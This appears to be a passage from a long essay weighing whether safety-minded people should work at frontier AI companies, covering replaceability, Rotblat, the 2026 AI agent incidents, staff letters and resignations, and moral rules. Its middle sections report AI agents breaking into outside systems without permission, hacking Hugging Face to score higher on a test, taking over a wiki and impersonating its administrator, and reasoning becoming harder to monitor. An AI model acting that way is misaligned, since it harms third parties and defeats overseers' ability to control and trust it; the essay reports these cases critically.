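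Glover concedes that side effects won't always settle whether someone should take the job. An obscure scientist much like George, with a large family and no other prospects, may have little influence on anyone and no better work to do. An AI engineer with several offers has a weaker excuse for taking the job.

### What does a recruit add?

The size of the effect depends on how likely the company is to find a substitute and how good the substitute is. Let h be the harm the engineer would do in the job and q the chance that the post stays empty if she refuses. Let s now stand for the substitute's productivity compared with hers, so that 0.95 means 95% as productive. If she accepts, the harm is h. If she refuses, there is a 1 − q chance that someone else does s × h instead. By accepting, she adds

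h × [q + (1 − q)(1 − s)]

The average employee in the invented example adds 5 in a million to the risk of catastrophe. If she refuses the job, and there is a 10% chance that it stays empty and a replacement would be 95% as productive, her refusal reduces the risk by 5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.7 in a million. This is only about a seventh of the risk her work would add. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction still prevents about 5,800 expected deaths.

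Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. If the post had a 50% chance of staying empty without her, she would add 2.6 in a million to the risk by taking it. If someone 20% more productive were sure to take it otherwise, as in George's case, she would reduce the risk by 1 in a million by taking it.

In the dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board, JackM in effect put q near 0 and s near 1, because he thought OpenAI had plenty of equally talented researchers available. Raemon in effect put s slightly lower, because a job offer is evidence that you would do the work a little better than the runner-up, and would therefore do slightly more harm if the work is harmful.

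80,000 Hours makes the same point in its career review and adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. The shortage is probably the more important consideration. A company that hires every good applicant it can find doesn't have a fixed number of posts, so each refusal leaves it one person short and q is close to 1. The charity also thinks replacement is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight, and that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if somebody else would do it.

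In its early days, the charity sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job was close to zero because someone else would otherwise do it, and it used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). If a job does a great deal of harm and replacement cancels half of it, the harm that remains is still large. The charity suggested asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

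The formula also leaves out what happens to the runner-up. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis on replaceability, calls this the iteration effect. If an engineer takes a job at Anthropic, the person she beats may go to OpenAI and displace someone else, who then goes to Google DeepMind. To find her total effect, one would have to add up every step. If the chain ends with somebody leaving AI for another industry, she has added little to the AI workforce. If it ends with someone filling a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, she has added one worker, even though Anthropic could easily have replaced her.

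### Good work is replaceable too

People often argue that taking a job does less harm if someone else would otherwise take it, but forget that the same reasoning reduces the benefit. In the invented example, the safety role at the company lowers the risk by 2 in a million. Suppose a slightly less gifted researcher would lower it by 1.5 in the same role, and the post has a 10% chance of staying empty. The engineer's net contribution is then only 2 − 0.9 × 1.5, or 0.65 in a million. If the nonprofit that also wants her has an even chance of finding nobody, and otherwise finds someone 80% as good, her net contribution there is 1.5 in a million, so counting the substitutes widens the nonprofit's lead.

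JackM would say that the runner-up at the company might not care about safety at all. If that person's work would do as much harm as good, the engineer adds the full 2 in a million and should take the company job. But people who apply to a safety team probably tend to care about safety already. Someone worried about extinction would differ more from the other applicants on a team that trains larger models, but Raemon objects to doing that job well. JackM's argument therefore works best for jobs that are partly about safety, where the company might otherwise hire someone who neglects that part.

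### When many people face the same choice

So far only the engineer has refused. Suppose a company has 100 posts and makes 100 offers, 60 of them to people who share her doubts. Another 20 qualified applicants without such doubts are waiting. If she alone refuses, one of the 20 takes her place. If all 60 refuse, the company fills 20 of their posts and leaves 40 empty, so each refusal has a two in three chance of leaving a post empty. If substitutes are 95% as productive, each refusal then prevents an average of 3.4 in a million, compared with about 0.25 in a million when she refuses alone.

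People's choices can be linked because one person influences another. Glover describes spirals in which a party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. Refusals to work for a company could spread in a similar way. Advice also links people's choices. A critic in *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist* argued that advice can be sound for one person but irresponsible when an organisation gives it to many. The critic was complaining that 80,000 Hours drew people away from political activism, which needs a committed core, but the point applies equally to a careers charity that sends hundreds of readers to AI companies. The charity can't treat each reader as the only one who will act on its advice.

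The case is harder when people reason alike but don't influence each other. If the engineer has read the same arguments as 59 others and weighs them in the same way, her refusal is evidence that they will refuse too, though it doesn't cause them to. Under evidential decision theory, she should count their refusals when she decides, but under causal decision theory she should count only the effects of her own choice. Carlsmith mentions that the decision theory of joining a harmful company can get complicated, but he doesn't think it rules such jobs out.

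The obvious reply to the argument from correlation is that some competitors would race regardless. She may be able to infer something from her own choice about engineers who share her fears, but very little about those who think the danger is nonsense, or about companies that employ mostly such people. If everyone like her refused, the worried people would be gone from the companies and the others would still be building. Glover makes a similar point about disarmament. It might be best if every country disarmed, but a country that does so alone may not survive.

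The strength of this reply depends on the job. If all the worried people refused to train larger models, the companies trying to hire them would probably slow down, even if their rivals didn't. If they all refused safety jobs, the same companies might move just as fast but less carefully. Correlation between people's decisions makes both effects larger, so it strengthens the case against capabilities work much more clearly than the case against safety work.

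### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat also joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, out of fear of a rival. In a 1989 interview, published by the Nuclear Museum as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he said he had realised in early 1939 that a bomb might be possible and had agonised over whether to work on it. That August he asked his old professor in Poland for advice, and the professor told him to follow his conscience but said that he himself would not do such work. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

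Rotblat arrived at the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled General Leslie Groves remarking over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. This shocked him, but he stayed. Later that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not building a bomb. Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he left because of this. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

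Rotblat didn't expect his departure to end the project, and wrote that nobody could have expected Groves to wind it up as soon as Germany was beaten. According to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the work went on at the same pace after Hitler's defeat. A principled refusal can improve the moral climate only if others know about it, and Rotblat's colleagues didn't know why he left. Security officers had compiled a file falsely accusing him of spying, and although they admitted it was worthless, they forbade him to tell his colleagues his reasons. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

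After the war he moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons, eventually with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Rotblat's resignation in December 1944 had close to zero effect on the bomb. Anyone calculating its effect at the time would have got that right but missed what he did over the next sixty years. Someone who refuses a job is free to do other things, and the most important of them may be impossible to foresee.

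But it isn't clear that Pugwash depended on Rotblat's leaving when he did. His biographer Brown (2025) writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that he resolved to campaign after the bombing of Japan, and that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated" than his own later account. At Pugwash he met former colleagues from the Manhattan Project who had come to share his concern. His later work also owed something to having joined the project, because he learned about the danger of an arms race from the physicist Niels Bohr at Los Alamos. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. With nobody to compare him with, we can't tell whether people who leave usually achieve more than people who stay, especially since we remember him partly because he achieved so much.

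Rotblat's story is better evidence about the claim that a rival will build the thing anyway. The Germans had practically abandoned their bomb by 1942, before he started work at Los Alamos. AI companies know much more about their rivals, who sell their models to the public, but an employee who stays because they believe others will race regardless still needs to check from time to time whether that's true. Rotblat left about two months after he learned that the Germans had given up. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason he did, but they stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, or feared for their careers.

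## What have staff achieved by staying, and what by leaving?

Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos after their original reason for being there had gone. Employees of AI companies have faced a similar choice since the summer of 2026. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers, and over a thousand employees signed a letter about the pace of the work. A few people then resigned with public warnings, while others agreed with most of those warnings but stayed.

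In 2024, Geoffrey Miller took for granted that AI companies are reckless and that safety-minded staff can't change them. The experience of staff who stayed or left tests both assumptions. The evidence of recklessness has grown. The claim that staff are powerless now looks too strong, although the changes that can be traced to staff are small compared with what many of them think is necessary.

### Are the companies reckless?

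A driver is reckless if she knows she is endangering people and continues without a good enough reason. To call an AI company reckless in this sense, one has to show that it is creating a serious danger, that its leaders know this, and that their reasons for continuing are not good enough.

They almost certainly know the risks. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the most senior employees worry most (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff had not really taken in the stakes. If he is right, "knowingly" describes Anthropic's staff better than OpenAI's, although he had considered Anthropic the more cautious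 company.

The danger is harder to measure, but during tests the companies' agents did things nobody had asked them to do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when the company's models got into outside systems without permission. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Staff found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. They found the fourth only while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, then widened the search to roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

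Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board for solving tasks and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it.

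Human mistakes explain part of this record. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a misconfiguration, then backed away from that explanation. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the episode in a list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But configuring a test badly doesn't answer a charge of carelessness. OpenAI's silence was worse than carelessness if Moody is right about the wiki.

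None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause one. In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than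 it looked from outside.

Anthropic itself raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the company's report. The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse.

If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough harm, it will not stay low for long. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much fuller access and examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR also estimated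 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

Amodei (2026) defends continued AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers work, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Both men may be right, in which case Anthropic is relying on a solution to alignment that it doesn't have.

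Competition excuses a single AI company more than it excuses the whole industry. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI would probably carry on, and OpenAI can say the same about Anthropic. "Reckless" therefore seems a fair word for the industry. Whether it is fair to a particular company depends a good deal on whether that company makes the others more careful.

### How safety practices spread

Amodei claims that Anthropic influences other AI companies through hiring. He says many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He gives no figures and has obvious reasons to believe in his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard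 for a small number of people. If it works, a candidate can also influence a company by telling it why she turned it down.

Some practices have clearly spread, beginning with written safety policies, which other companies adopted after Anthropic published its own in 2023. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That autumn Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had just fired from its safety staff.

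These are all ways of finding out about a danger, but none of them makes a company stop when it finds one. Anthropic weakened the best-known promise to stop when it revised its responsible scaling policy in early 2026. Calvin complains that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. He also objects that Anthropic added a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.

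Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that stops alone may only fall behind. But the old commitment was valuable because it would have bound Anthropic even when stopping hurt its business, and anyone who took a job there because of that commitment now has less to rely on.

In the same exchange, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for a Californian AI safety law, strict safeguards against biological misuse and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. This makes it hard to credit safety staff with a careful decision. Even if they argued for it for months, the company may have made it for legal or commercial reasons.

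### Research that finds a problem

Safety staff also publish research, which people outside the company can use regardless of what its managers do. Before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni started a position paper on "chain of thought monitorability" with researchers from across the industry. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another program can check it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. The paper called this a new and fragile opportunity. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why the reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni worked on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable.

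The three now write that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying much the same. The researchers described a useful safeguard and persuaded people at several companies to care about it, but it weakened anyway. Without them, it might have weakened faster or without anybody noticing. Still, their work seems to have influenced the companies' understanding more than the models they build.

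### The July letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and a later version lists 1,386. According to Korbak and colleagues' letter, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to be able to slow down if it needed to, because competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, but they did not call for a slowdown.

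Amodei signed the letter, as did several other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so it was hardly a staff revolt and is poor evidence that staff can influence their bosses. It more strongly suggests that the people in charge see the danger, which makes it harder to excuse them for carrying on. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported complaints of virtue signalling and regulatory capture, and the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could theoretically stop itself. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, partly anticipated this objection. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

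The letter had a traceable effect. Fortune (2026) quoted a blog post in which Anthropic said that some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed, and promised to say more about how it would contribute. Later in September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in the models' capabilities. Nolan also writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to staff concern, while they investigated what their agents had done.

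It is unclear how much the pauses slowed the companies. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best released model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the changes of pace were a good first step, but the world needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

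The signatories asked the government for tools for pacing AI development. In November, Amodei noted that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is much less than they asked for, and the letter may not have been the reason for it.

### Six weeks of waiting

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was prepared to extend it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

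Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, put the announcement into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. On this estimate, every two or three weeks of waiting postpones dangerous capabilities by about one day. If a hundred safety staff deserved all the credit, each would be responsible for a little over half an hour of the postponement.

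Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

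In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day version Amodei wants governments to require would delay it by 126. During the wait, researchers would go on using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his own standard, Anthropic's voluntary wait provides at most a tenth of the delay that would help. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

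All these figures come from one very uncertain model, and a delay can be useful even if it doesn't postpone anything for long. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, that protection will last. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. Archimedes asked whether the pause might be safety-washing, since Anthropic might have reached a point where it would have used its computing power for post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a trick. If so, safety staff contribute just by being there, because a company's public promises are more believable when some of its employees would expose a lie.

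### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can expose a lie only if they dare to. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who together had been involved in much of what staff achieved that year. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. Balesni had been discussing the monitorability commitments with board members and senior executives.

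The reasons for the dismissals are in dispute, and the letter from the three gives only their side. In it, they deny leaking information to the press and say that their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs and followed the rules at the time. Wang had opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive. According to the letter, she did so by accident, because the IT department had not removed access she no longer needed.

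But even if OpenAI had good grounds, the episode shows that influence from inside is fragile, because it depends on permission that the company can withdraw abruptly. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that if behaviour the company considered normal a month earlier could get someone fired, everyone had to guess what was allowed. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported their warning about a "chilling" effect. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access.

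### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and announced that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He would count merely holding AI progress at its present pace as a possible win. He thinks engineers can build the means to do this, but that political will and legal protection for companies that agree to restrain themselves together are missing.

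Benton chose to go to METR because the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside finding out, and he doubts that politicians will act on a danger they can't see. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check whether they follow adequate safety standards.

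METR has already made some of this public. Its president described the incidents to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). But an outside evaluator needs the companies to give it access, and it can measure only what existing methods allow. Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests.

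Coxon, 27, announced his resignation in the second week of September after three years pretraining models at the two companies. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) quotes him saying that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left the industry altogether. His case is easier than Benton's because he did capabilities work. When he left, Anthropic lost someone who made its models stronger, even if it could largely replace him. Benton had to give up safety work in one place to do it in another.

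David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Whoever took over the reports may be less willing to include unwelcome findings, and the good done by a public warning has to outweigh that risk of leaving.

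Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's warning and grew further when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown.

But Coxon had help from people who stayed. Researchers had been leaving AI companies with similar warnings for years, but Nolan points out that this time two current Anthropic employees, Hubinger and Marks, publicly backed much of what Coxon said. In doing so, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled more easily than it can dismiss the person who leads its alignment research.

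Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic. Benton, whom he used to manage, vouches for his sincerity and notes that he has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. Hubinger's position is coherent. He believes that the danger comes mostly from future models and that nobody has a plan for dealing with it. If he is right, someone who might find a plan has a reason to keep looking, and to do it at Anthropic if he thinks that is the best place. The weakness of this position is that Anthropic gets closer to superintelligence in the meantime.

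### Who slowed the companies down?

One could credit the people who left for what happened in 2026, since the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress soon after Benton and Coxon resigned. One could equally credit those who stayed, since the July letter came first and Anthropic mentioned it when it promised to do more.

The companies' leaders gave other reasons. Altman said, according to Axios, that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that he had felt it "viscerally". In his September essay, Amodei named two things that convinced him, one being that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Both men might have said the same if no employee had signed the letter or resigned, or they might have kept quiet if public attention had not made it easier to speak. All of this happened within about ten weeks, and nobody can observe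 how 2026 would have gone without the letter or without Coxon's resignation.

The same difficulty affects the case for Anthropic's existence, and so for working there. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI might have written a safety policy later, or a worse one, but it would also have had one fewer competitor. Amodei admits that his strategy works best when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

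We also see only part of what staff do. A researcher who talks her managers out of a dangerous release may never be allowed to mention it, and someone who resigns quietly gets no press coverage. And we don't see the times when a respected safety team reassured managers or officials who would otherwise have been more careful. We therefore can't learn much about which choice usually does more good by counting the known successes on each side.

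The July letter and the outside assessments that researchers inside the companies helped to carry out show that staff can change something, so Miller is wrong if he meant that they can change nothing. The record so far supports him if he meant that they can't change enough, since the clearest slowdown any of the companies has announced gives the world a few extra days.

### Bengio's appeal to leave

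On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He writes that he is not judging people who stay, and that they have real reasons to, especially the information and resources they can use for good. But he asks them to think honestly about whether they want to take part in something that may bring humanity to the edge of disaster, a worry he explained away himself for years.

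This is consistent, because Bengio is writing to thousands of people whose jobs he doesn't know, and general advice can be sound even if some readers have good reason to ignore it. He also needs AI developers to come and work with him, whereas Miller wants them to feel ashamed.

Bengio first argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He had just briefed the UN Security Council on the incidents with AI agents, and Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches there. Altman said that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio agrees, but says the companies' leaders don't act as if they believe it. They have to satisfy shareholders, make a profit and keep up in a race, and they have made safety research a lower priority.

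He thinks no country or company is prepared to build self-improving AI safely, so he rejects the argument that America must get there before China, and each company's belief that it must get there before the others. He doesn't expect enough regulation in time either. But he says staff have somewhere else to go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million to its work, but it lacks time and people.

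RogerDearnaley's comment on the training delay puts numbers on the argument that Bengio rejects. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Then Anthropic would double the risk of disaster, from 20% to 40%, by dropping out while the others raced on. Bengio could reply that if none of the companies is ready, the gap between them may be much smaller than 20 points. He could also reply that the rivals might go more slowly without competition from Anthropic. If that raised their chance of success above 80%, dropping out would be the better choice.

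Bengio's letter is persuasive for someone who trains more powerful models, because she would give up little that makes the world safer, and LawZero or a similar organisation could use her skills. It is less persuasive for a safety researcher. The companies' safety efforts may do some good even if they are not enough, so she still has to compare her current work with what she could do at LawZero. Bengio also writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that would be a problem for LawZero too, since nobody building advanced AI can promise zero risk. And because he appeals to people who put safety first, the companies would be left with staff who don't if those people followed his advice.

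That last worry also keeps many employees where they are. Benton, who knows a number of them, says they feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Bengio sees something less admirable in this mood. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race with "almost resignation" and decided to concentrate on doing their own work as safely as they could.

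Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the researchers whom OpenAI had fired, gave the opposite advice in the same week. They had more reason than most to tell people to leave, but they urged their former colleagues to stay alert and keep holding the company to its mission, because so much of the world's safety depended on them. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to say clearly how employees may work with independent safety organisations. A safety researcher at OpenAI can watch how the company responds. If it refuses both requests, she will find it hard to learn things inside that outsiders can act on, and that access was the main reason Bengio gave for staying.

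## Is there a moral rule against helping these companies, whatever the consequences?

Both Bengio and the researchers OpenAI fired based their advice on what staff can still achieve. Someone who believes in a deontological bar would instead start with a rule against helping to build something that may kill everyone.

Few people in this dispute think consequences never matter. Most are closer to what Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Deontological Bars?*, calls constraint consequentialists, who try to do as much good as they can without breaking certain firm rules. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks what those rules are, because two groups who fear AI each suspect the other of breaking one. People who campaign for a pause think there may be a rule against supporting AI companies. People who work with the more careful companies think there may be a rule against some kinds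 of mass activism, which can involve alliances with populist politicians, oversimplified slogans, and protests where nobody controls who turns up.

### Three attempts at a rule

Alexander starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A bad leader's policies can kill thousands of people, so an assassin could claim to be saving lives. One reason to refrain is that the assassin is probably wrong about what would happen next, and would get chaos or tyranny instead of a better government. Even an assassin who is right has reason to refrain, because far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and if they all acted on their forecasts, every leader would face constant assassination attempts. The only stable arrangement is for everyone to hold back, including the few whose forecasts are good.

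This suggests the familiar test of acting only on principles you could want everyone to follow. The test rules out assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army. There would be no more wars if every country did that, but it would be disastrous for Ukraine to do it alone. Most moral decisions are like Ukraine's, because nobody else has to make the same choice.

Alexander's second test is not to be the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine can keep its army because other countries have armies too, while an assassin breaks a norm that most people keep. He admits that it's hard to say when a norm has stopped working. After several attempts on Donald Trump's life, someone eager for revenge could claim that the norm against assassination has collapsed. Alexander doesn't think even a successful attempt would justify retaliation, but he has no precise reason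 and suspects the test needs common sense.

He thinks this test fails in a more ordinary case. If he exaggerated the merits of a very good charity on his blog so that readers gave it more money, he wouldn't be breaking a working norm, because so many people mislead their readers online. Yet he thinks it would be wrong.

Alexander's final version combines the two. It forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that keeping it would leave you at the mercy of an enemy who breaks it. Ukraine may therefore keep its army, because its enemies would certainly keep theirs, but Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' lies aren't directed at him and don't doom him if he stays honest. He is uneasy about this version too. If being honest meant losing 10% of his subscribers, or 10% of the votes for his political causes, he thinks he would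 still have to be honest. He can't say what loss would be large enough to change that, and he isn't sure any would.

### Is the AI job more like an army or a prison camp?

Alexander concludes that neither group is breaking a moral rule. AI companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so a norm against supporting them hardly exists. He also sees no one who is holding back from supporting the worst companies and would be betrayed by people supporting the best one. On activism, he finds it hard to think of a weaker norm than the one against mass politics. He is less comfortable with this conclusion, because it means a movement could be as unscrupulous as the worst existing ones without breaking any norm. He suggests that campaigners should perhaps behave no worse than average, or no worse than their direct opponents.

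He also mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. He admits that his reasoning about AI companies would justify taking that job too. To turn it down, he thinks, you would have to act as though everyone will follow your rule while knowing they won't, which makes it hard to explain why Ukraine is allowed to keep its army. He ends with a half-joking alternative he calls the Early Christian Strategy: do the right thing every time, even if that means disarming alone.

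Alexander's final rule may work better for the case of the guard than he suggests. He clears the supporters of AI companies mainly because so many people already support them. That is the second test, which he had rejected because it would let him mislead his readers. The final rule lets you break a norm only if it is already broken and keeping it would put you at an enemy's mercy. Refusing to be a guard wouldn't do that, so the rule still forbids the job. It permits a job at an AI company only if refusing would be something like disarming in front of an enemy.

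Anthropic's leaders can argue that it would be, because less careful rivals would carry on if the company stopped. But an army protects a country by keeping invaders out, and building a powerful system first doesn't by itself keep anyone else from building a dangerous one. Anthropic would have to use its lead, for example to win better laws or to defend people against other companies' systems. A single engineer has an even weaker claim, closer to that of the blogger who loses a tenth of his subscribers, because her refusal would hardly affect the race unless many others refused too.

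The first half of the rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because two descriptions of her principle fit what she is doing, and only one leads to a bad result. If everyone worked only for the least irresponsible company, its rivals would have no staff and the race would end. If everyone worked for the company they *believed* was least irresponsible, they would spread out over several companies, since people disagree about which one that is, and the race would go on much as it does now.

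### An engineer who sees no danger

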